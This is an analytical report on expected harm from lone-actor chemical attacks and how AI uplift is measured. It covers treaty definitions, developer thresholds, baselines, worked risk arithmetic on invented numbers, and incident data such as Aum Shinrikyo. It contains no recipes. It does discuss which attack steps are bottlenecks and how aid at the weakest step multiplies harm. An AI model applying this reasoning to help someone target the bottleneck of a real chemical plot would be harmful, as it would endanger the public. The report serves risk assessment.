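# Expected harm from rare chemical attacks: how small changes in feasibility are assessed, with and without AI

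## Lone attackers, chemical weapons and the meaning of uplift

A chemical attack by one person that injures or kills a hundred people is very unlikely in any given year. Governments, researchers and AI companies still have to judge how much a small rise in that probability matters to decide what to spend, restrict or delay to prevent such an attack. Their usual measure is expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, usually stated as casualties or deaths per year. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question more pressing because they can explain technical subjects to people who never studied them.

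Nerve agents, such as sarin, are highly toxic chemicals that disrupt the nervous system. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers, argued that AI and off-the-shelf chemistry software can make the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". The phrase comes close to a contradiction, since a marginal change is a small one. Even a doubling can be small. If a chance rises from one in a million to two in a million, it doubles but increases by only one in a million.

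Such a change is consequential only if a successful attack does a great deal of harm. Jogalekar grants that AI may not lead to a spread of home laboratories and mass casualties, but he thinks that even a few more successful attacks could seriously disrupt a country's political and social life. In unstable or autocratic states, he adds, they could lead to power grabs and the suspension of civil liberties. What he means by "consequentially" therefore depends in good part on how societies react, which casualty counts don't measure.

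Expected harm also depends on how many people might try. An unnoticeably small increase in each person's chance of success can add up across many would-be attackers, but it adds almost nothing if hardly anyone wants to attack. The increase also has to come from the AI. If the same person could have got the same help from a search engine, the risk already existed. The help must also apply to the bottleneck, the step at which the attacker would most likely have failed. Jogalekar's technical argument, that AI weakens the barrier created by controls on materials, concerns this last condition.

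### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines them much more broadly than as shells or bombs full of poison, and its definition depends on purpose. Article II, as published by the treaty's oversight body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), covers any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

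This test is called the general purpose criterion. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty lists the permitted purposes and bans all others. The treaty also has schedules, which list chemicals for inspectors to track, but a chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any of them.

Ordinary industrial chemicals can therefore count as chemical weapons. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives the example of a very widely used industrial substance that is on no schedule and that attackers have recently used as a weapon. The user does not have to be an army. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* concludes that the same substance becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it in an act of terrorism or any other act meant to harm or kill.

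An assessor who counts only attacks with military agents will undercount chemical attacks. Jogalekar's article is mainly about nerve agents, which are one type of chemical weapon. An estimate for nerve agents does not apply to the deliberate release of an industrial chemical, which differs in both difficulty and likely harm.

### How chemical harm differs from biological harm

AI companies often treat chemical and biological weapons as one category, although the two do harm in different ways. The scale of a chemical attack depends on how much is released and how many people it reaches, because a chemical does not reproduce. A contagious pathogen multiplies in each person it infects, so a small release can in principle grow into an epidemic.

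Not every biological agent is contagious. ATrain Education's *Bioterrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, notes that smallpox can pass from person to person but anthrax cannot. Merck Manual's *What is a mass-casualty weapon?* warns that chemical contamination can reach rescuers and sometimes nearby areas, though this does not increase the amount of poison. Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, legally count as both chemical and biological weapons.

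The difference affects which risks developers study. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous AI capabilities, puts biological and chemical threats in a single category. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model's "High" rating for biological and chemical capability may therefore be based almost entirely on biological evidence.

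Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent document from a rival developer, has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It is hard to see how one release of a poison that does not spread could do that much damage. The case for worrying about chemical attacks depends more on how often they might happen than on a pandemic-sized worst case.

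### Lone actors and novices

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without the help of a group or state. Researchers differ on where to draw the boundary. For example, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) studied lone actors in *An Army of One* together with "autonomous cells", small groups that act without a larger organisation.

"Lone" describes how an attacker is organised, whatever their skill, so a professional chemist who acts alone is a lone actor. A novice is a person with little or some basic scientific training but no expertise in the relevant field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines chemical novices as people who have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and have at most an unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the field,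 or equivalent experience. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The paper gives a reason for each limit. It argues that people with no training could not carry out a model's instructions and would fail at one stage after another. Experts could plan an attack without the model, so their results would mix the ability they already had with what the model added. The two limits leave the group that a model might newly enable.

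OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. A chemistry graduate would fit Anthropic's description but be too expert for the study by Gupta and colleagues. The word "novices" can therefore refer to different groups of people in different assessments.

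### Feasibility, baseline and uplift

Feasibility is the probability that a given actor who tries to carry out an attack succeeds. The chance of an attack in a given year also depends on how many people try. Feasibility also depends on how success is defined, since a plan can deliver the agent as intended without causing the intended casualties. Gupta and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the chance of each outcome separately for each chemical attack plan.

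Uplift is the increase in an actor's capability or chance of success due to an AI model, compared with a baseline of what the same actor could achieve without the model. A chatbot that gives accurate answers about a dangerous subject may provide no uplift if those answers are easy to find by searching. Gupta and colleagues therefore hold that harmful output alone does not measure uplift. California's legislators took a similar view in Senate Bill 53, their 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model.

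Assessors disagree about where to set the baseline:

- Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group internet access through a traditional search engine.
- OpenAI compares with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.
- *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI.
- Anthropic, for its threshold on novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

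The choice of baseline can determine the result. A new model may add a lot to what people could do in 2021 but very little to what they could do last month with a competitor's product. The 2021 baseline is needed to show how much has changed since AI arrived, and the recent one to isolate the new model's own contribution.

Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to what exists without it, and absolute risk is the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if developers keep moving the baseline, absolute risk can climb without anyone detecting it. Suppose ten models are released in succession, and each raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth of what it was with the previous model. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal effect, but after the tenth release the chance is about 2.6 times what it was before the first.

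No single company controls absolute risk. Anthropic once committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It has since dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that society's risk depends on all developers together and that a careful company that paused alone might leave development to careless ones. The argument has some force, but it leaves open who is responsible for the total risk when each company contributes a little.

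### Where "mass casualty" begins

Here, a mass-casualty attack means one that kills or injures at least 100 people. Gupta and colleagues use the same threshold, but it is a convention, and other bodies use different ones.

Doctors often define a mass-casualty incident without setting a minimum number of casualties. Madsen (2026), in *Overview of Incidents Involving Mass-Casualty Weapons*, defines it as one with enough casualties to overwhelm the available medical resources, so thirty poisoned people could qualify in a small town but not in a large city.

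Lawmakers need a casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, and those in California and New York have lowered theirs. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of Senate Bill 53 gave the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted law sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that New York's legislature made a similar change to the RAISE Act, replacing "100 or more" dead or seriously injured with "more than 50".

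The companies' own definitions require far greater harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, though it adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. Anthropic gives no figure but reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. A chemical attack that gravely injured a hundred people would be well above the thresholds in California and New York law but far below OpenAI's.

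The unit of harm matters as much as the number, especially for chemical weapons. The OPCW notes that blister agents cause many casualties, of whom only a small percentage die. A hypothetical attack that kills 3 people and injures 150, 40 of them seriously, would cause 153 casualties, well above the threshold of 100. Its 43 deaths and serious injuries would fall just short of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and its 3 deaths would be far below the 100 deaths in California's earlier draft. An expected-harm estimate would count this attack as 3 if measured in deaths and 153 if measured in casualties, a roughly fiftyfold difference even if the probability is the same.

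### Why lone actors are a separate case

Potential lone attackers far outnumber groups capable of chemical warfare, and lone attackers already carry out most deadly terrorism in Western countries. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026), which summarises the yearly Global Terrorism Index, attributes 93 per cent of recent fatal attacks in the West to them. According to the institute's website, Vision of Humanity, they are three times as likely to carry an attack through as groups of two or more.

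One likely reason is that lone attackers are harder to detect. Groups have to communicate, and the police can detect that communication. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, described the common assumption that lone actors avoid these "tripwires", and built a database of 120 cases to investigate it. The advantage may be smaller for a chemical plot, which takes more preparation than an attack with a knife or a car. The index's figures are evidence of how many lone attackers there are, but poor evidence of how likely they are to succeed with chemicals, because the figures cover every kind of terrorism, including attacks that need no scientific skill.

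Lone attackers are, however, at a disadvantage in skill and resources. Craciunas and Muro observe in *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* that lone attacks are generally less complex than group plots. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors' CBRN plots have historically been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal terrorist organisations. They still considered lone actors a genuine threat, at least for the mass disruption they could cause. At a research event reported in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Pinson said that such people hardly behave like "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", but that the authorities cannot ignore them.

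Lone actors dominate terrorism in the West but have played a minor part in chemical and biological terrorism there. This could be because they lack the skill or the interest. If the main reason is lack of skill, a tool that supplies it deserves attention, but AI would change much less if the reason is lack of interest. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors and autonomous cells largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their capabilities. If that still holds, AI could raise the chance of success for people who would have tried anyway, and it could also lead people to try who would otherwise have chosen a simpler weapon. A study that compares novices planning an attack with and without a chatbot can detect the first effect but not the second.

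## How expected harm is calculated and what a small change in feasibility adds

A single calculation covers both a higher chance of success and additional attempts. Its logic comes from engineering, where analysts apply it to rare accidents such as reactor failures.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists scenarios, each with a description (s), a probability (p) and a measure of damage (x). The risk is the whole list, a "set of triplets" (s, p, x). Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites this definition for the rule that a risk estimate must include both the probabilities and the consequences of failure.

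Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because multiplying them can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent minor accident. Nine casualties every year and a 3 per cent yearly chance of 300 casualties both average 9 a year, but a hospital would prepare for them very differently. They wanted analysts to draw a curve showing the probability that harm reaches or exceeds each level, and a family of curves where the frequencies are uncertain. Analysts can still reduce the curves to one number, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this loses a great deal of information.

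They also answered the criticism that no list of scenarios is ever complete. The analyst adds a line called "other" and estimates its probability from the available evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the line has happened yet, because any scenario that had happened would be listed separately. Not every model does this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that attackers may succeed by routes its model omits, but sets the probability of those routes to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimate.

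### The formula

Expected harm is the single number that Kaplan and Garrick warned about. For one type of attack, the calculation is:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm if the attack succeeds**

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a 2005 study of how the US Department of Homeland Security should divide money among cities, uses nearly the same formula. RAND multiplies threat (the probability of an attack on a given target in a given period) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack does damage) and consequence (the expected damage if it does). It recommended that the department always define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. RAND accepted that an expected value can misrepresent rare, extreme events, but noted that estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions when there is little historical data.

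From here on, this report uses an invented example whose numbers describe no real weapon. Suppose that ten people a year attempt the same kind of attack. The attack has four steps, A to D, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. An attempt succeeds only if all four steps succeed, so its feasibility is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Ten attempts therefore produce 0.03 successes a year on average. If each success causes 300 casualties, expected harm is 0.03 × 300 = 9 casualties a year.

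No actual year would have 9 casualties. About 97 years in 100 would have none, and almost all the others would have 300.

The figure of 300 casualties per successful attack could itself be an average. Suppose that half of successful attacks cause 20 casualties, 40 per cent cause 100, and 10 per cent cause 2,500. The average is still 300 and expected harm is still 9 casualties a year, but five-sixths of that harm comes from attacks that happen about once in 333 years. A distribution like this, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total, is called heavy-tailed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that its simulations probably underestimate total risk in such cases, and advises modelling the extremes separately.

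### Equal additions and equal percentages

The table shows expected casualties per year if a new tool improves one step and leaves the other three unchanged. It covers three different improvements, each starting from 9 casualties per year.

| Step | Starting probability | After adding 0.05 | After a 10 per cent gain | If the step became certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 18 |
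| B | 0.2 | 11.25 | 9.9 | 45 |
| C | 0.3 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 30 |
| D | 0.1 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 90 |

Adding 0.05 to step D, the bottleneck, raises the total five times as much as adding it to step A. The total rises in the same proportion as the step, and 0.05 is half of step D's 0.1 but only a tenth of step A's 0.5.

Reliability engineers reached this result while working out which part of a machine to improve. In 1969 Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by how fast the system's reliability changes when only that component's reliability changes. Rausand's *Component Importance* shows that when every component has to work, the least reliable one is the most important by this measure. An attack chain also needs every step to work, but the attacker is the one trying to improve it.

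By contrast, raising the probability of any one step by a tenth of its own value always has the same effect, increasing expected harm from 9 to 9.9 casualties a year. A claim that AI makes a step "10 per cent more likely to succeed" is therefore ambiguous. At step D, it could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.11, which adds 0.9 casualties a year, or from 0.1 to 0.2, which adds 9.

Percentage gains also compound. A tool that improved each of the four steps by 10 per cent would raise expected harm by 46 per cent, to 13.2, though a test of any single step would show only a slight effect.

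The last column of the table shows the most that help with one step can raise the total, which Rausand calls the improvement potential. Making step A certain to succeed would only double the total, while doing the same for step D would multiply it by ten. Steps that are already likely to succeed have little room to improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore does not estimate AI's effect on steps of a cyberattack that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time. Making such a step certain to succeed would raise the total by less than 18 per cent.

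The weakest step can also change. If help with step D raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.25, step B would become the weakest, and adding 0.05 to step B would then raise the overall probability most.

The rule reverses when an attacker has several possible routes and needs only one to work. Rausand shows that a small increase in reliability then raises the overall chance of success most when it goes to the most reliable component. If every route is unlikely to work, it matters little which one improves, but a route's weakness is no longer a reason to worry about help with it.

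### Why the record would not show the change

In the middle case in the table, step B rises from 0.2 to 0.25. This raises feasibility from 0.003 to 0.00375, a relative increase of 25 per cent but an absolute one of only 0.075 percentage points. Expected harm rises by 2.25 casualties a year.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 3.0 to 3.7 per cent, and the average wait between successes falls from about 33 years to 27. Thirty years without a success would be unsurprising either way, with a probability of about 41 per cent before the change and 32 per cent after it. An analyst who knew the old rate exactly would need roughly 3,500 years of records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

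Larger changes are easier to rule out. If feasibility rose tenfold, the chance of a decade without a successful attack would fall from 74 per cent to about 5 per cent, so such a decade would be good evidence against a rise of that size. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly uses the lack of recent biological weapons attacks to set an upper limit on their risk.

Attempts are more informative than successes because there are more of them. If attempts rose by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5 a year, the same statistical test would need only about 11 years of data to detect the change. That assumes every attempt is discovered, which is doubtful for plots that fail unnoticed at the first step. The historical record of chemical plots gives base rates, but to assess a small change in feasibility, an assessor has to estimate the probability of each step directly.

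### Where AI could enter the formula

AI could increase the number of attempts, either because more people try or because each person tries more often. It could also improve the odds of success at one or more steps, or increase the harm from a successful attack. Because these three terms are multiplied, a 10 per cent rise in any one of them takes the example from 9 to 9.9, and a 10 per cent rise in all three takes it to about 12.

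*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses similar categories for cyberattacks. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" is a higher chance of success, and "target uplift" is the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. In the paper's models of nine types of cyberattack, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk, and no single factor stood out.

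That result may not apply to chemistry. A cybercriminal can send the same attack to thousands of targets for little extra time or money, whereas each chemical attempt takes time and materials, so AI would probably increase attempts per person by less. Another finding is more likely to apply. The nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues asked for estimates disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, cannot exceed 1. Careful tests of how well people perform each step, with and without AI, therefore don't reduce the uncertainty in the most uncertain terms.

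The terms can also affect one another. If an attack becomes easier, more people may attempt it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that one could expect this but leaves it out of the calculation. In the example, raising the probability of step D from 0.1 to 0.15 increases expected harm from 9 to 13.5. If the higher chance of success also led to two more attempts a year, expected harm would be 16.2.

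Defences reduce the same terms. According to RAND, intelligence work addresses threat, stronger protection of targets addresses vulnerability, and emergency preparedness addresses consequences. An AI system that helped investigators or hospitals would lower expected harm, and a full account of AI's effect would subtract that reduction from any increase AI causes.

### When steps share a cause

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the right answer only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. In practice, success at different steps often depends on the same factor, most obviously the attacker's skill.

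Suppose half of the ten attackers are skilled and have 1.5 times the average probability of success at every step, while the other half have 0.5 times the average. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so multiplying them would still give 9 casualties a year, but the correct figure is about 23. A skilled attacker's advantage multiplies across all four steps, which makes a successful attack about five times as likely as the averages imply. The unskilled attackers' lower chances don't offset this increase, because the chance implied by the averages was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

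The multiplication works again if each probability applies only to people who have passed the earlier steps, since they are more skilled than the original ten. Here the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25, 0.42 and about 0.146, and ten attempts with those probabilities produce the correct 23. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines its step probabilities this way, and it can also represent skill as a separate factor that affects several steps. Testing a new group of people on each step and multiplying the averages can give the wrong result.

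A small AI improvement for skilled attackers can also add more expected harm than a large one for unskilled attackers. The skilled half accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the expected harm. If AI doubled the unskilled attackers' chances at every step, each would be 16 times as likely to succeed overall, and expected harm would rise by about 4 casualties a year. If AI instead improved the skilled attackers' chances by 10 per cent at each step, expected harm would rise by more than 10. The comparison could reverse if there were many more unskilled attackers than skilled ones.

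The chance of success and the size of the harm can have a common cause too. Suppose five attackers choose modest plans that would cause 100 casualties each, and five choose ambitious plans that would cause 500. The average is still 300. If the modest plans succeed 5 times in 1,000 and the ambitious ones once in 1,000, average feasibility is still 0.003, but expected harm is 5 casualties a year, not the 9 obtained by multiplying the averages. If the odds are reversed, perhaps because experts choose the ambitious plans, expected harm is 13.

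The number of attempts may also depend on the odds of success. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that a patient attacker waits for a good opportunity, and so attacks less often but succeeds more often than an impatient one. The probability of success "given that an attack occurs" therefore depends partly on how the attacker decides when to act. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) warns that weaknesses in methods based on the formula can make them less useful for deciding what to protect. These criticisms apply most to assessors who estimate each term separately. Calculating expected harm for each kind of attacker and then adding up the results avoids much of the problem.

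### Repeated tries

The example also assumes that one failure ends an attempt. If an attacker could try step D five times, and each try independently had a 0.1 chance of success, the probability of completing the step would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Expected harm would rise from 9 to about 37 casualties a year, even though the attacker's skill had not improved.

But a probability of 0.1 can also mean that one attacker in ten is able to do the step and the other nine never will be. Five tries by the same attacker are then no more likely to succeed than one, and expected harm stays at 9. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is how often something happens over repeated trials, from probability, which in their usage expresses how much someone knows. In the first case 0.1 is a frequency, each attacker's own success rate, while in the second it is a probability, because the assessor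 doesn't know which attackers are able.

How much AI adds to the risk depends on why attackers fail. If failure is mostly bad luck, an attacker needs time and persistence, and AI matters to the extent that it makes another attempt quicker or cheaper. If attackers fail because they lack the ability, AI matters only if it gives them that ability. A study that gives each participant one attempt cannot distinguish bad luck from lack of ability.

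Each new try uses up the attacker's money and gives neighbours, suppliers and police another chance to notice something. An assessor who counts five tries as five separate attempts, and also raises the step's probability to allow for persistence, has counted the same tries twice.

### The weapon an attacker would otherwise have used

An attacker who turns to chemicals with AI's help might otherwise have used a gun or a bomb. The harm that AI adds is then the harm from the chemical attack minus the harm the other attack would have caused, which can be negative.

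For example, suppose that AI raises step D from 0.1 to 0.15. The expected harm from the ten people already planning chemical attacks rises from 9 to 13.5 casualties a year. Suppose also that the better odds attract ten people who would otherwise have carried out shootings, with an average of 2 casualties per plot. Chemical attacks now account for 27 expected casualties a year, three times as many as before. But the shootings would have caused 20, so the expected total from both weapons falls from 29 to 27.

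The answer depends heavily on the casualty figure used for shootings. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), a preliminary count by a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 1,306 plots and attacks between January 2023 and July 2024. Firearms featured in 745 of them, which killed 291 people and injured 290, including perpetrators. That is about 0.8 casualties per plot, which is low because police stopped more than half of the plots before any attack. If the figure for shootings is 0.8 instead of 2, the switch to chemicals would add about 10 casualties a year rather than remove 2.

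Counting only deaths reverses the result again. START's figures give about 0.4 deaths per firearms plot. Suppose a successful chemical attack in the example kills 10 of its 300 casualties. Before the switch, the two kinds of attack together would cause about 4.2 expected deaths a year, nearly all from guns. After the switch, they would cause 0.9.

Terrorist attacks with guns are unusually deadly. Scientific American's *Gun Terrorism Is the Deadliest Kind* describes a study by Robert Tessler and colleagues of 2,817 attacks in the United States, Canada, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand from 2002 to 2016. Fewer than 10 per cent of the attacks involved firearms, but these caused 55 per cent of the deaths. Neither source deals specifically with people determined to cause mass casualties, who matter most here and would probably plan a deadlier shooting than the average. START's data also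 include hate crimes and violence in schools and workplaces.

Some chemical attacks would not replace an attack with another weapon. If AI leads someone to attack who would otherwise have hurt nobody, all of the harm is additional, as is any extra harm from people already committed to chemicals. A person who chooses chemicals over a gun may also go back to the gun if the chemical plot fails, so the shooting is delayed but not prevented.

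Evidence that terrorists switch methods comes mainly from airports. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. Strengthening embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, leaving the total number of incidents unchanged.

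A meta-analysis reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime prevention research, also found more non-hijacking attacks after airports tightened security. Four of the five studies it covers used data from the same two decades as Enders and Sandler, so it adds little independent support.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, argue that attackers do not always switch. Research on ordinary crime shows that displacement is "far from inevitable", and that prevention sometimes reduces crimes it did not target. They studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, and found a mix of switching and wider reductions, depending on the method, target and weapon.

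All of these studies cover cases where one kind of attack became harder. AI would make one kind easier, and people may not move towards an easier method as readily as they move away from a harder one. The studies also concern transnational terrorists and organised groups, whose choices may differ from those of a lone actor. The evidence justifies including substitution in the calculation but does not provide a rate for it.

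Even a reliable rate would not settle whether a switch made people safer. In the example with 2 casualties per shooting, total expected harm fell slightly, from 29 to 27, but the average wait for a chemical attack with 300 casualties also fell, from 33 years to 11. Kaplan and Garrick would draw the two situations as curves that cross, because one has more small attacks and the other has more large ones. They held that when curves cross, neither risk is simply bigger.

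## What past chemical plots show about frequency and casualties

Assessors usually take the starting values for the expected-harm formula from past plots. The main public record is POICN (Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors), a database that START compiled from news reports, court documents and other open sources. Binder and Ackerman (2019) explain in *Pick Your POICN* that most earlier research on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or on a few prominent cases, largely because no comprehensive database existed.

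### What POICN counts

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers incidents with an ideological motive. It lists attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", which are signs that someone may be laying the groundwork for a plot. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a study of US strategy, gives the discovery of a weapons manual as an example of a proto-plot.

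Binder and Ackerman described 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in the POICN database. A larger database now builds on POICN, according to START's *Unconventional Weapons and Technology Division Launches CBRN Data Suite and Portal*. Binder's *Foundational Datasets* (2025) reports that it holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. About 77 per cent of the events involved chemicals. Both databases leave out crimes with no ideological motive, such as the poisoning of a business rival. The National Academies believe these crimes are even more common.

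Many reports of chemical plots are doubtful. Newspapers exaggerate, governments may hide or inflate attacks, and sometimes nobody can tell whether an event was an attack at all. POICN's compilers kept the borderline cases but rated them, so that each user can decide which to leave out. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, explain how this works:

- Coders score every source for objectivity and competence.
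- They count the independent sources that report an event, ignoring any source with a low score. Two sources with the same bias, or from the same publisher, count as one.
- A separate rating covers events whose facts are agreed but whose nature is not. In one case dozens of people died of a disease, and the evidence could not show whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate.
- Coders also flag details, such as the number of victims, that only one source gives or that sources dispute.

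Of the first 449 events, from 1990 to 2010, only 223 received the highest rating for validity. The choice of cases affects the results, because the share of events in which the authorities caught someone changed by 13 percentage points when Ackerman and Pinson kept only those 223.

### From plots to mass casualties

Gupta and colleagues used the POICN database to set the thresholds for their test of an AI model. They counted 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. They excluded vague proto-plots and cases in which the agent's holder seemed to want only to make threats, but they do not mention excluding weakly sourced cases. Someone used an agent in 214 of the plots (55 per cent), and 11 plots (3 per cent) led to 100 or more casualties.

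Of the 214 uses, 11 (about 5 per cent) caused at least 100 casualties. This percentage is imprecise because there were so few large attacks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9 per cent. Over roughly three decades, the counts average about 12 plots and 7 uses a year worldwide, and about one mass-casualty attack every three years.

Many of these attackers were not trying to hurt a hundred people, so five per cent is not the success rate of those who were. For example, anti-abortion attackers, who probably wanted to close clinics, account for 22 of the 284 attacks in Binder's database. The National Academies report that at least half of about 400 chemical incidents were of "heightened interest", meaning that they involved at least five casualties, a military agent or a fairly sophisticated weapon. If half of the 214 uses were serious in this sense, and all eleven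 large attacks were among them, the rate for serious attacks would be about 10 per cent.

Some of the largest casualty counts are doubtful too. The Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian guerrilla movement, reportedly killed 200 people and wounded 300 in a chemical attack in 1996, but the National Academies question whether the report is true. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, found doubts about either the casualty numbers or the perpetrators' intentions in every large case it considered. The National Academies therefore estimate that chemical terrorism caused from 150 to more than 900 deaths and from 2,400 to about 6,600 injuries between 1990 and 2020. That is about 5 to 29 deaths a year, or 80 to 240 deaths and injuries combined.

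The National Academies attribute most of the casualties to fewer than a dozen perpetrators, and could confirm deaths in only about 12 per cent of chemical uses and injuries in about 40 per cent. Five organisations, among them Islamic State and the Taliban, carried out 100 of the roughly 200 uses. Attacks by the same group share its skills and methods, so 214 uses provide less information than 214 unrelated attacks would, and the true uncertainty is wider than 3 to 9 per cent. Binder found that at least 43 per cent of attacks took place during an active insurgency, so a rate based on these attacks is a poor guide to what one person can do in a peaceful country.

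### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had money, trained chemists and years to prepare. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. The National Academies count 12 deaths in Tokyo, 54 people in serious or critical condition and more than a thousand with mild symptoms. They attribute 28 chemical incidents to the cult, in 16 of which it used chemicals.

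The cult had hoped to kill far more people. The National Academies conclude that even a well-funded organisation that can make nerve agents may lack an equally sophisticated way to deliver them. This case offers some reassurance about lone actors, who have fewer resources, but it involves only one group, and some of its difficulties may have been specific to that group.

Estimates of the number of people killed or injured in Tokyo vary about fivefold. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, put it at over 5,000, probably because their figure includes people who sought medical care without clear signs of poisoning. Even on the lower count, there were almost 90 casualties for each death. Tokyo was one of the worst terrorist attacks on record by casualties, though its death toll was comparable to that of a bad mass shooting.

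### What lone actors have done

The National Academies count 38 identified individuals who pursued chemical weapons for ideological reasons between 1990 and 2020, eight of whom used them. The real number may be higher, because nobody has identified the perpetrators of another 58 uses.

It is unclear whether lone actors carry out their chemical plots more or less often than groups do. When Pinson presented POICN data for 1990 to 2011, START reported that 51 per cent of CBRN events involving lone actors or small autonomous cells became attacks, compared with 42 per cent for formal organisations. That fits the earlier finding by Ackerman and Pinson that lone actors mostly attempt what they are able to do. But in the National Academies' figures, 8 of 38 individuals (21 per cent) went on to use a chemical, compared with 28 of 78 organisations (36 per cent). Pinson included all CBRN weapons. Pinson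 also counted events, while the National Academies counted perpetrators, so a few people who attacked repeatedly could explain part of the difference.

Ideology matters as well. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right CBRN terrorism as mainly the work of lone actors. In Binder's data, only 2 of 22 right-wing events got as far as an attack.

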